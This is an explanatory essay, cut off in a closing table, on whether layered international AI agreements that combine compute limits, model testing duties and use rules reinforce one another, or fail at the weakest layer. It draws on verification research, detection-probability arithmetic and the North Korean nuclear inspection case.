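# Do layered AI treaty obligations add up to more assurance, or fail at the weakest layer?

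## What a layered AI agreement is and how compliance would be checked

A layered AI agreement is an agreement between states that combines limits on the computing power developers may use to train or run AI models, duties to test those models for dangerous abilities, and rules on how people may use them. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several such agreements since 2023, but no government has signed one. They appeal partly because a state that breaks one rule might also have to evade the checks on the others. Critics answer that a cheater needs only one way around the agreement and will look for the easiest.

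"Compute" means computing power, measured in operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) or chip-hours. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a state trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ and truthfully declares the run. Inspectors find that the declaration matches the data center's power records. The state's intelligence agency then copies the model onto a few hundred chips in an office building and uses it to break into other countries' power grids. The state has kept the compute limit, but it also promised to submit its models for testing and not to use them for attacks. The question is whether those two promises make anyone more likely to discover this use of the model.

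This case is plausible. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, point out that testing a country's public AI products would miss any model that runs in private, including one that carries out cyber attacks. Most of the checks they study are for activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months. A secret deployment on a few hundred chips could use too little power to distinguish from a meter's measurement error, and so few people would need to know about it that a whistleblower is unlikely. They think security features inside the chips, or devices that intercept the data passing between chips, might still cover small deployments, but engineers have yet to build much of that equipment and test it against attacks. They also concede that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be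 dangerous.

### The three layers

In the compute layer, states promise that nobody in their territory will train a model using more than a set number of operations, or that anyone who does will first accept oversight. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as its threshold for models with "systemic risk".

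Compute appeals to treaty drafters because it is physical. Chips pass through customs, and large data centers draw a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can see. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so there are few places to start counting. The checking would fall to customs officials, cloud companies that report how much their customers use, and inspectors from another state or an international body. Finding a data center doesn't show what it is being used for. Power records may help, since the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help tell AI training from other computing. Developers can also get around the agreement by renting chips in a country outside it, a workaround the UN board raises.

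In the evaluation layer, states promise that developers will test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons, and will hold back any model that fails. An auditor may see only the model's answers, as an ordinary user would, or may get access to its inner workings and permission to retrain it. The auditor could be the developer, a private testing organization such as METR or Apollo Research, or an AI safety institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The UK and US institutes set some precedent in 2024 by jointly testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But test results can shift when the tester rewords the prompts, and the UK institute wrote that year that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Measurements of a training run are fairly easy to interpret, but inspectors often can't tell what a test score means.

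The use layer covers what happens to a finished model. States might promise to test a model before deploying it widely, to filter dangerous requests, or to keep frontier models out of particular military roles. Outsiders can observe public products, the location of the chips and, with the operator's cooperation, logs of the model's inputs and outputs. Cloud companies could ask customers who they are and what they intend to do, much as banks do. The rest of the checking falls mostly to national regulators, whistleblowers and foreign intelligence services. This layer leaves the least physical evidence of the three, because a trained model is a file that somebody can copy, and the same chips can be used for a hospital's work and then for an attack.

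### From declaration to response

Verification means checking that the parties follow the rules they agreed to. It normally starts with a declaration, in which a state or company reports which large data centers it has and what it did with them. The verifier, which could be another government or an international agency, checks the report and passes its finding to whoever has the power to respond, and then the cycle repeats.

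Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as declared?
- Did that work obey the rules?
- Did the declared data centers do anything large that nobody declared?
- Are there large data centers, or scattered collections of chips, that nobody declared at all?

A verifier with good answers to all four questions can conclude that large-scale AI work in that country complied. The office-building deployment would be an undeclared use of chips, but it would be too small for this method to cover reliably.

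The word "layer" has two meanings in the literature. It can mean a kind of obligation together with the checks on it, as in the compute, evaluation and use layers. Baker and colleagues use it to mean a complete set of similar checks, with at least one for each of their four questions. They count a whistleblower program as a whole layer, because an insider could in principle reveal any of the four kinds of violation. Under the first meaning, the program is one check among several, and it may serve all three layers at once. When Baker and colleagues conclude that states could build six largely independent layers, they mean six ways of checking the same conduct, and they do not claim that testing duties back up compute limits. From here on, "layer" means a kind of obligation.

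Two numbers describe how good a check is. The first, the detection probability, is the chance that the verifier finds a violation by a given route in time to respond. A route is one way of breaking the agreement, such as a hidden data center or a falsified test. The timing matters. Suppose inspectors visit a data center once a year, on a random day, and always recognize a forbidden training run in progress. A three-month run still has only about a one-in-four chance of overlapping with the visit. Good logs would let the inspectors discover the other runs afterwards, but by then the model exists and somebody may have copied it.

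Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms, which are findings that point to a violation where there was none. Suppose a verifier checks the power use of 200 data centers every month, and each check has a 1% chance of mistaking innocent work for forbidden training. The verifier would get about 24 false alarms a year. If one real violation takes place that year and the check has a 90% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 28 is real. The verifier could make the check less sensitive, which would miss more violations, or could treat each alarm as a reason to investigate further.

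Baker and colleagues favor increasing scrutiny in steps. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate the specific site, then demand more intrusive checks there. The next steps would be a temporary shutdown of the cluster and partial penalties. If a state refused to cooperate, the other parties could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation.

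These checks can detect a violation but not stop it. Baker and colleagues treat detection and enforcement as separate jobs, and the nuclear system separates them too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects, and when a state appears to have broken the rules, it mainly reports to the UN Security Council and leaves enforcement to governments. For AI, governments could respond with sanctions, export controls, abandoning their own restraint or, in the extreme case, cyber or military attack. All of these also harm the state that uses them, which gives it a reason to ignore violations. A few technical measures would both detect and stop violations, such as chips that run only approved work, but they depend on hardware that a determined state could not tamper with.

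The time available to act also depends on the layer. If inspectors find a forbidden training run halfway through, a government can cut power to the building. If they find that an agency has been secretly running a model, the government can promise to delete it, but someone then has to verify that no copy remains.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 is a useful example because it is short and built from earlier proposals. It is conditional, meaning that a developer may go ahead with a large training run unless the auditors decide that the risk is unacceptable.

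It begins with a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues give no figure and leave it to the safety institutes to set one, to revise it, and to decide what counts toward it. Cloud companies would have to know their customers and report how much compute they use, so that a developer who rents chips can't cross the line unnoticed. Once a developer crosses it, three audits follow:

- The safety institutes, or other public bodies, test the model itself, with access to at least some of its inner workings. They do this at intervals during development.
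- Accredited private auditors inspect the developer's information security. An outsider who steals a model can strip out its safeguards.
- Similar auditors look at governance, meaning how the company manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously.

The institutes may also ask for a safety case, a structured argument from the developer that the risks stay below a set level. If the safety case doesn't convince them, development has to pause. To check that states comply, the treaty relies on tracking chip sales, remote monitoring of data centers and on-site inspections, possibly by an international institution. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models and, according to the proposal, would need both the United States and China to be effective.

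Testing during development can reveal problems while the model is still in one place and the state can still stop the training run. Scholefield and colleagues also argue that governments could require security audits and customer checks fairly soon, without waiting for new chips.

But the compute threshold is both an obligation and the test that determines which models are audited. If the threshold were 10²⁵, the model in the opening example would fall just below it, and no institute would test it. The institutes could add criteria besides compute, which would help, but the treaty doesn't require them to. So in this design the evaluation layer can't make up for a compute threshold set in the wrong place. The treaty covers use even less. The institutes would consider the risk of malicious use when they assess a model, and cloud companies would screen customers, but no provision addresses a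 government that secretly runs an approved model on its own chips.

The pause also depends on national governments. Scholefield and colleagues describe a network of institutes with authority to pause development, but their provisions make states responsible for carrying it out. Because in-depth testing requires security clearances, an institute may be able to do it only on models developed in its own country. Other countries would then have to accept its results. The Lowy Institute article objects that a country with leading AI companies might go easy on them, or use inspections abroad to spy on their rivals. It suggests that countries without such companies, including Australia, could do some of the checking. That would ease the conflict of interest, provided the countries that own the models give them access.

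### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding agreement yet appears to combine compute limits, testing duties and use rules with international verification. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no compute limit.

The two most prominent texts of the autumn are voluntary. In September, company executives signed the White House Accord with President Trump. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) described it as mainly self-regulation. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November, but the United States and China did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the signers promised outside testing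 "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common risk limits.

The September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The two sides did agree to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they planned to use that dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Shared testing methods could one day support an evaluation layer, but they give neither side a way to check what the other is doing.

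The most ambitious request has come from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He suggested starting with a set of safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). This is closest to an evaluation layer, with no explicit compute limit. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety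 Framework*, 2026), so someone else will have to push for the framework.

A year is short, given the state of verification tools. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, sets out three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for verification built into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It expects any early system to start with self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to forge.

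## The case that independent checks reinforce one another

The first tools for verifying an AI agreement will be imperfect, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight. Supporters of layered agreements accept this but argue that several imperfect checks can together do what none could do alone. Engineers call this defense in depth and commonly use it in nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity.

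*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the value of layered defenses with an accident. On January 23, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the breakup of the aircraft made two more useless, and the last, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented the detonation. The paper's lesson, in words adapted from the US nuclear regulator, is to build defenses so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

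They were writing about how developers and regulators should manage dangerous models, not about treaties. And Goldsboro was an accident, so nobody was trying to defeat the switches. A state that cheats on a treaty will study the checks and try to get around them, so supporters have to show that the reasoning still works against an opponent.

### How the chances combine

Suppose a state secretly uses a declared data center for a forbidden training run. Three checks might find it, with these illustrative probabilities: 0.5 for a power meter, 0.4 for interviews with staff, and 0.3 for foreign intelligence. The probabilities add up to 1.2, which can't be a probability. Adding them counts some cases twice, such as those where the meter and the interviews both find the run.

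It's easier to work out the chance that the run escapes. It escapes the meter with probability 1 − 0.5, the interviews with probability 1 − 0.4 and the intelligence service with probability 1 − 0.3. If the checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, these chances multiply to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. In every other case at least one check finds the run, so the total detection probability is

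1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) = 1 − 0.21 = 0.79.

The combined detection probability of 0.79 is well above the 0.5 of the best single check. Each new check removes a share of the remaining chance of escape, so the interviews raise the total from 0.5 to 0.7 and the intelligence service raises it to 0.79. The gains shrink, but enough mediocre checks can still give a high total. Six independent checks with a detection probability of only 0.3 each would give 0.88, and they may be easier to build and negotiate than one that is nearly perfect.

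The higher total detection probability also makes cheating less worthwhile. If P is that probability, G is the state's gain from undetected cheating, and L is its loss if caught, then cheating benefits the state on average only if (1 − P) × G is larger than P × L. With the power meter alone, the gain only has to exceed the loss, but with all three checks it has to be almost 3.8 times the loss. So a set of checks can deter a state even though it would miss one violation in five, provided that somebody actually imposes the loss.

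The formula applies only if all the checks can find the same violation and are independent. A power meter adds nothing to the chance of finding a falsified safety test, so the formula can't simply include every check in an agreement. Checks also aren't independent if one cause can disable several of them at once, as the breakup of the bomber did.

### Six sets of checks

Baker and colleagues set out to find roughly that in July 2025. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and grouped the most promising methods into six sets.

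| Set of checks | What the verifier observes | How a state might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Signed records, made by the chip, of which code and data produced a model or an output | Exploit a flaw in the chip, or add one during manufacture |
| Network taps | A random sample of the data passing between chips or servers | Encrypt the data, or use connections that the taps don't cover |
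| Analog sensors | Power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Hide a small job within the measurement error, or fake the declared results |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees report in confidence | Use a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Slips and contradictions in what employees tell inspectors | Choose staff who can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and material from hacked systems | Strong counterintelligence |

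On-chip features show most directly what a chip is doing, because verifiers using any other method have to infer it from outside. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which can then keep the signed records. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets a verifier run an agreed test on a secret model and receive only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined.

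The verifier combines the sensors with a second method. It repeats randomly chosen segments of the declared training run on chips it trusts and checks that the results roughly match. It then compares the declared work with the power readings. If the chips drew more power than that work needed, or took suspiciously long over it, they may also have been doing something else.

Baker and colleagues call the six sets "largely independent" because each could in principle answer all four of their questions, and because the sets rest on different assumptions. On-chip checks depend on the inspected state's own chips being secure. Taps and sensors use separate devices that both sides can examine. The staff-based checks rely on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret, and a flaw in a chip would not make that any easier.

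The word "largely" is necessary because one check can partly depend on others. For example, manufacturers could build chips that block forbidden work, even in hidden data centers. But someone would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, probably with the help of other checks such as human sources and satellite images. Baker and colleagues also say that a regime is only as robust as its answer to whichever of the four questions it covers worst.

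The bigger problem is that half of the list isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the three hardware-based sets until research makes substantial progress. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Replacing insecure AI chips would be expensive, since four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors could go onto existing chips, but precise measurements might require millions of devices, one for every chip. The strongest taps would also require new designs for the hardware that connects the chips.

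The technical tools were still not ready to deploy in December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise. He thinks that if governments agreed to halt training now, they would probably have to switch off data centers and check compliance with inspectors, satellites and similar methods.

Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could start soon, since all three have precedents and need little new technology. But nobody knows how well they would work, and a violator could weaken all three by using a small, well-vetted team. Six largely independent sets of checks are therefore still more a research goal than something a treaty could use now.

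Researchers in both the US and China seem to share the goal. The US-China paper by Shih and colleagues treats its three approaches as complementary, and much of the RAND list would fit under them. Interviews are a form of oversight, a chip's signed record is a form of proof, and a power meter is part of the infrastructure. The paper also considers how the two countries could conduct verification research that both would trust. This matters for the formula because a device that only one side trusts may add little to the other side's confidence.

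### Tracking the chips

Monitoring devices work only in data centers that the verifier knows about, so *AI 2040: Plan A* begins with finding the chips. In this detailed scenario, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would locate most existing chips in giant data centers and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Then they would move the chips to licensed sites where each side can send auditors. The plan estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips and that the equipment to monitor the sites would take one to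 two years to develop.

The cost looks modest by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with the plan's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, estimate that the first round of hardware would cost under $10 billion and that each new data center would cost perhaps 0.1–1% more. They also report his estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that states could declare.

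The checks in this scheme reinforce one another, because a state that wanted to hide chips would have to get them past factory auditors, explain their absence from the customer records and keep their electricity use inconspicuous. But 98.5% is less reassuring than it sounds. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's estimate, with 80% confidence, that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal. The commenter puts the median at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. A reply notes that this figure doesn't allow for the chance of detecting the project.

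Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips as large-scale, so the hidden stock could be hundreds of times bigger than what their checks aim to find. Plan A accepts the gap because it predicts that a secret project will fall behind the open ones. Astral Codex Ten reports its calculation that a state using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is a forecast about AI progress, and better tracking can't make it true. If researchers find ways to train dangerous models with much less compute, the same 1.5% becomes a much larger problem.

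### What the formula leaves out

The product formula treats each check as a separate chance to catch the cheater. Supporters also argue that the checks reinforce one another. If they are right, the formula may understate what several checks can do.

One reason independent checks reinforce one another is that a cheater has to keep several kinds of evidence consistent. Suppose a state declares three months of weather simulation on 10,000 chips but was actually training a model. The power readings and the traffic between the chips have to look like weather simulation. When the verifier repeats a random part of the declared work, the results have to match. The accounts have to show a plausible reason for the spending, and the staff have to describe the same project. Each record might pass on its own and still conflict with another, so a verifier who compares them can find a violation that every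 individual check missed.

The three kinds of obligation could also support each other. For example, if a tested model performs far better than its declared training compute would predict, the developer may have understated the compute. The result would justify questions but wouldn't prove a violation, because the developer may instead have found a better algorithm.

Evading the checks also requires people's help. To defeat on-chip checks, a state might need specialists to find a flaw, technicians to tamper with the chips, or someone inside a factory to change the design. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about a design change, because it needs several approvals. A state could hide a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees might talk. The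 whistleblower program therefore makes the chip checks and the satellite images harder to evade, even if both are weak by themselves.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. The paper on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, lists 287 contributors. If each of them knew about a violation and had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With a team of 20, it would be 18%. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to keep the group small for this reason. They also warn that AI could take over much of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

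Plan A would counter this with "total research transparency", under which outsiders could see nearly everything that AI researchers see. A METR employee who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that informed outsiders, including researchers at rival companies, could then point out violations in real time. The same writer calls the proposal "a very tall order". Companies would have to give up enormously valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

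Finally, a verifier can use the results of one check to decide where to use another. In the earlier example, monthly power checks at 200 data centers produced 24 false alarms a year and had a 90% chance of catching one real violation. Suppose inspectors now visit after every alarm, and that they recognize a real violation nine times out of ten and wrongly accuse an innocent site one time in a hundred. On average they would confirm 0.81 real violations and 0.24 false ones a year. About three in four confirmed alarms would be real, compared with one alarm in 28 before the visits. But the chance of catching the violation would fall from 90% to 81%, because both checks now have to detect it. The formula describes a verifier who acts on any alarm, but one who waits for confirmation has a much stronger case to bring to other governments.

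### North Korea, 1992–2006

International inspectors saw checks reinforce one another in North Korea. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. The next month, it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, including wipes from surfaces in the plant that separated the plutonium. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and chemical separation removes the americium that has built up, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The laboratories found signs of separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium that North Korea presented also didn't match the waste it said the separation had produced. North Korea had probably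 made more plutonium than it admitted, though inspectors couldn't tell from the samples how much more.

American satellite images suggested where to look for the rest of the evidence. They showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold nuclear waste, and signs that North Korea had tried to disguise them. Waste from those sites could have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium the country had made. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military, and in March announced that it would leave the treaty.

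Less than a year after inspections began, the IAEA had laboratory results that contradicted the declaration, images of suspicious sites and a refusal to let anyone visit them. The laboratory results made the images significant, and the inspectors used the images to identify which buildings to ask to visit. A visit to the declared buildings alone might not have exposed the false declaration, but the combined evidence did.

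The response was much weaker. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which in May 1993 urged the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. The following spring it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about past production. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze, but the agreement put off the full accounting for the earlier plutonium until the new reactors were well under way.

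The freeze held for eight years, which was a real benefit. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the oil shipments stopped, and the freeze collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The case supports the claim that different checks can together expose a lie, even when the state is trying to hide it. But all the checks concerned one obligation, to declare nuclear material, so the case offers little evidence on whether a testing duty would make up for a weak compute limit. AI inspectors would also have a harder job, since a copied model leaves no physical residue to sample. The main problem in 1993 was that the IAEA had no power to make North Korea open two sites it already knew it needed to see, and better detection wouldn't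 have solved that.

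## The case that the weakest layer decides

Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration because plutonium leaves traces they could sample. A state that plans to cheat on an AI agreement can look for violations that leave less evidence and choose the one with the poorest checks. On the weakest-layer view, the agreement therefore protects only as well as its least effective layer.

Suppose a state is considering three ways to violate the treaty. The verifier has an 80% chance of finding a hidden data center, a 60% chance of spotting a falsified safety test, and a 10% chance of noticing that an agency is secretly running a model on a few hundred chips. The product formula gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about a 93% chance of catching a state that tries all three. A state that uses only the secret deployment has a 10% chance of being caught, even if better satellites raise the chance of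 finding a hidden data center to 99%.

### The weak-link rule

Supporters of stacked checks accept this reasoning. Baker and colleagues, who proposed the six sets of checks, argue that a state has to defeat the verifier on only one of their four questions, and that a rational state will choose the one where it is least likely to get caught, which they call the regime's "weak link". The regime's overall detection probability is then roughly the lowest of the four. Critics extend the rule to whole layers, since a state that can't hide a data center may be able to falsify a test or misuse an approved model.

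Baker and colleagues note two exceptions. A state might take a riskier route because the safest one costs too much. It might also combine small violations, such as some unreported work in declared data centers and some in a hidden one. Depending on the checks, the combination could be easier or harder to catch than one large violation. They suggest a safety margin, for example setting the threshold for each kind of violation at half the overall threshold.

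Listner, Canty and colleagues model the exception about cost in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, a paper on nuclear safeguards. They score each route to a weapon for technical difficulty, time and cost. In their model, success by the easiest route is worth 1 to the state, and success by a route that scores two and a half times worse is worth 0.4. Suppose that getting caught is worth −0.5. If the state has a 50% chance of escaping detection on the easy route, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With a 70% chance of escape on the hard route, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.13. The state does better on the easy route even though inspectors are more likely to catch it there.

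This exception may not help much with AI. Copying a finished model and running it on a few hundred chips is hard to detect and much cheaper than building a secret data center.

People who guard nuclear sites use the same rule. The International Training Course's 2007 lesson *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* has students map the paths an intruder could take to the nuclear material. A typical site has hundreds of paths, and the most vulnerable one determines the whole site's rating. The barriers on each path, such as a fence, a building and a vault, reinforce one another because the intruder has to get past all of them, but at each barrier the intruder can choose between the door and the wall.

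Much of the disagreement about layered agreements is over whether a violator must get past every layer or only one. A state that trains a very large model in a declared data center would have to deal with the compute records, then the safety tests, then the rules on use. A state that trains a model just below the compute threshold, as in the opening example, may never face the tests. The course calls this kind of shortcut a "jump" and gives the example of a building where the enclosure that holds the target shares a wall with the outer area, which lets an intruder skip the room in between.

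Critics differ on which layer is weakest. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that reasoning models can gain abilities from extra computing during use, without a new training run, so compute limits may stop tracking what models can do. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that formal safety tests before release can keep up with the range of risks and the speed of change, so evaluations may prove little. Governments may also fail to enforce the rules at home, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect of China in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*.

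### A treaty with an adversary

Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue first that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, and that AI is a means of getting the power to shape one. A treaty that limits the means but not the goals gives each side a reason to cheat.

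They then argue that AI is the wrong kind of thing for arms control. Treaties on weapons rely on what they call "count-and-cap" verification, in which inspectors count the weapons and check the total against a ceiling. AI is a general-purpose capability. Within a single day, one model can help a lawyer with a brief, a criminal with phishing emails and a biologist with a protein, and an inspector would find nothing different in the inventory. Countries compete over computing power, chip factories, engineers and electricity, all of which also have ordinary economic uses. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that meaningful verification is "almost impossible against an adversary regime". (A note says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, working from a conversation with one of the authors, and that the authors edited it.)

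They cite evidence that existing controls leak. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services, without importing them.

Dodge and Hochberg also expect a treaty to bind the United States and China unequally. American companies would more or less obey it, because American courts and regulators enforce treaties. They argue that the Communist Party would make sure nobody enforced it in China. They think Beijing favors AI arms control because it plans to cheat and because a slowdown would help it catch up. They see precedents in Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and in the Soviet record on nuclear agreements. They add, without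 giving an example, that arms control kept the United States from learning about the weapons it covered, while a cheater could go on learning.

If they are right, a treaty would do harm as well as fail. They say that Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, led to some of the technology and trained people ending up in weapons programs. They think the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in 2025 would similarly spread American technology, and would also slow the leader down. They call multilateral frameworks "a diversion at best" and in reality "an attack vector". Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, cloud access, software and expertise.

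The counting argument is strongest for the use layer, because nothing about a copied model shows what its owner will do with it. It is weaker for compute. Dodge and Hochberg say that chip-hours can't be inspected or capped, yet their own policy depends on tracking chips and keeping them out of certain countries. They could answer that the US government can police its own exporters without China's permission, but the smuggling they describe happened under that kind of policy, with no inspectors in China.

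The argument about unequal compliance depends partly on the argument about verification. If inspectors could reliably see what Chinese data centers were doing, it would matter less whether Chinese courts enforced the treaty. The Versailles example also shows a different problem from the one the paper finds in AI. By the paper's own account, the other powers knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond, so better detection would not have helped.

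### A reason to stay in

A state can announce that it is leaving a treaty rather than cheat in secret, as North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Verification makes no difference in that case because the state has already made its exit public.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a similar point its central objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US-China slowdown. Monitoring can help show whether a state has broken an observable obligation, but it can't give the state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Friedman reports that the plan's own analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at roughly 48%, or about 6% a year if the risk were constant.

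He thinks the problem starts with the bargain itself. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably reject it for the same reasons. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. More checks can't fix this, because they don't change who gains from the deal. Daley, who is more hopeful about monitoring, agrees that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

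Friedman also disputes that verification can be "trustless", meaning that it works even between states that don't trust each other. Both sides would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring equipment, the rules of evidence and whoever settles disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. An extra check may reduce a state's dependence on one of these, but it also adds equipment to trust and disputes to settle.

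Friedman objects to a comprehensive deal that arrives all at once. He still recommends "a gradual, layered arms-control architecture" that would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. He thinks measures such as shared tests for specific catastrophic abilities and visits to declared civilian data centers could be worthwhile.

A collapse could also leave the world in more danger than before, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A would pause software progress from about 2030 while the stock of computing power kept growing, roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, developers could resume with far more computing power and advance much faster. This is a serious objection to Plan A, but not to layers in general. Adding a limit on the total stock of chips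 would reduce the danger.

### False confidence and harder negotiations

Critics also argue that added layers lead governments to believe they have verified compliance better than they have. Koonin, a Hoover Institution fellow and former US under secretary of energy for science, warns that attempts at comprehensive control would produce "the illusion of safety without substance". A government that received clean reports on every declared data center might spend less on intelligence or on protecting its power grid, even though the reports did not cover models on undeclared chips.

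Koonin bases the warning on how little there is to detect. Nuclear programs need large plants and special materials. Biological weapons programs need less, but investigators can still look for orders of dangerous DNA sequences or unexplained vaccination campaigns. He says AI leaves even less to detect, with no unique observable footprint. That is a fair description of small models and copied ones, but too strong for the largest training runs, which occupy big data centers for months.

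He also expects authoritarian states to treat compliance as optional, so a general treaty would mainly restrain their competitors. But he supports agreements on narrow subjects, such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons and attacks on nuclear command systems, where harmful uses are easier to separate from beneficial ones.

The other objection is that each layer makes the agreement harder to negotiate. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers a fairly simple US-China deal in which each side declares its training runs above a set size and allows them to be monitored. To check a declaration, the other side might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and how busy the chips are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the declaring country can mobilize computing power and which sites do national security work.

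Daley argues that the problem then reinforces itself. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. Opponents of the deal on that other side use the uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the original fear. Better analysis tools don't necessarily help, because software that finds a violation in the data may also find secrets there.

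Daley's example has only one obligation. An agreement with three would probably give negotiators more to dispute, since tests could reveal what a model can do and checks on use could reveal military operations. Daley still favors limited monitoring, mainly to give each side early warning of the other's progress.

### Three claims of different strength

The weakest-layer view contains three claims: that the weakest layer determines the total assurance, that the other layers add nothing, and that they do harm. Critics of layering don't all hold the same ones.

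| Source | Position on the three claims | What they would support |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | The weakest link sets the total, with exceptions | Several checks on each of the four questions |
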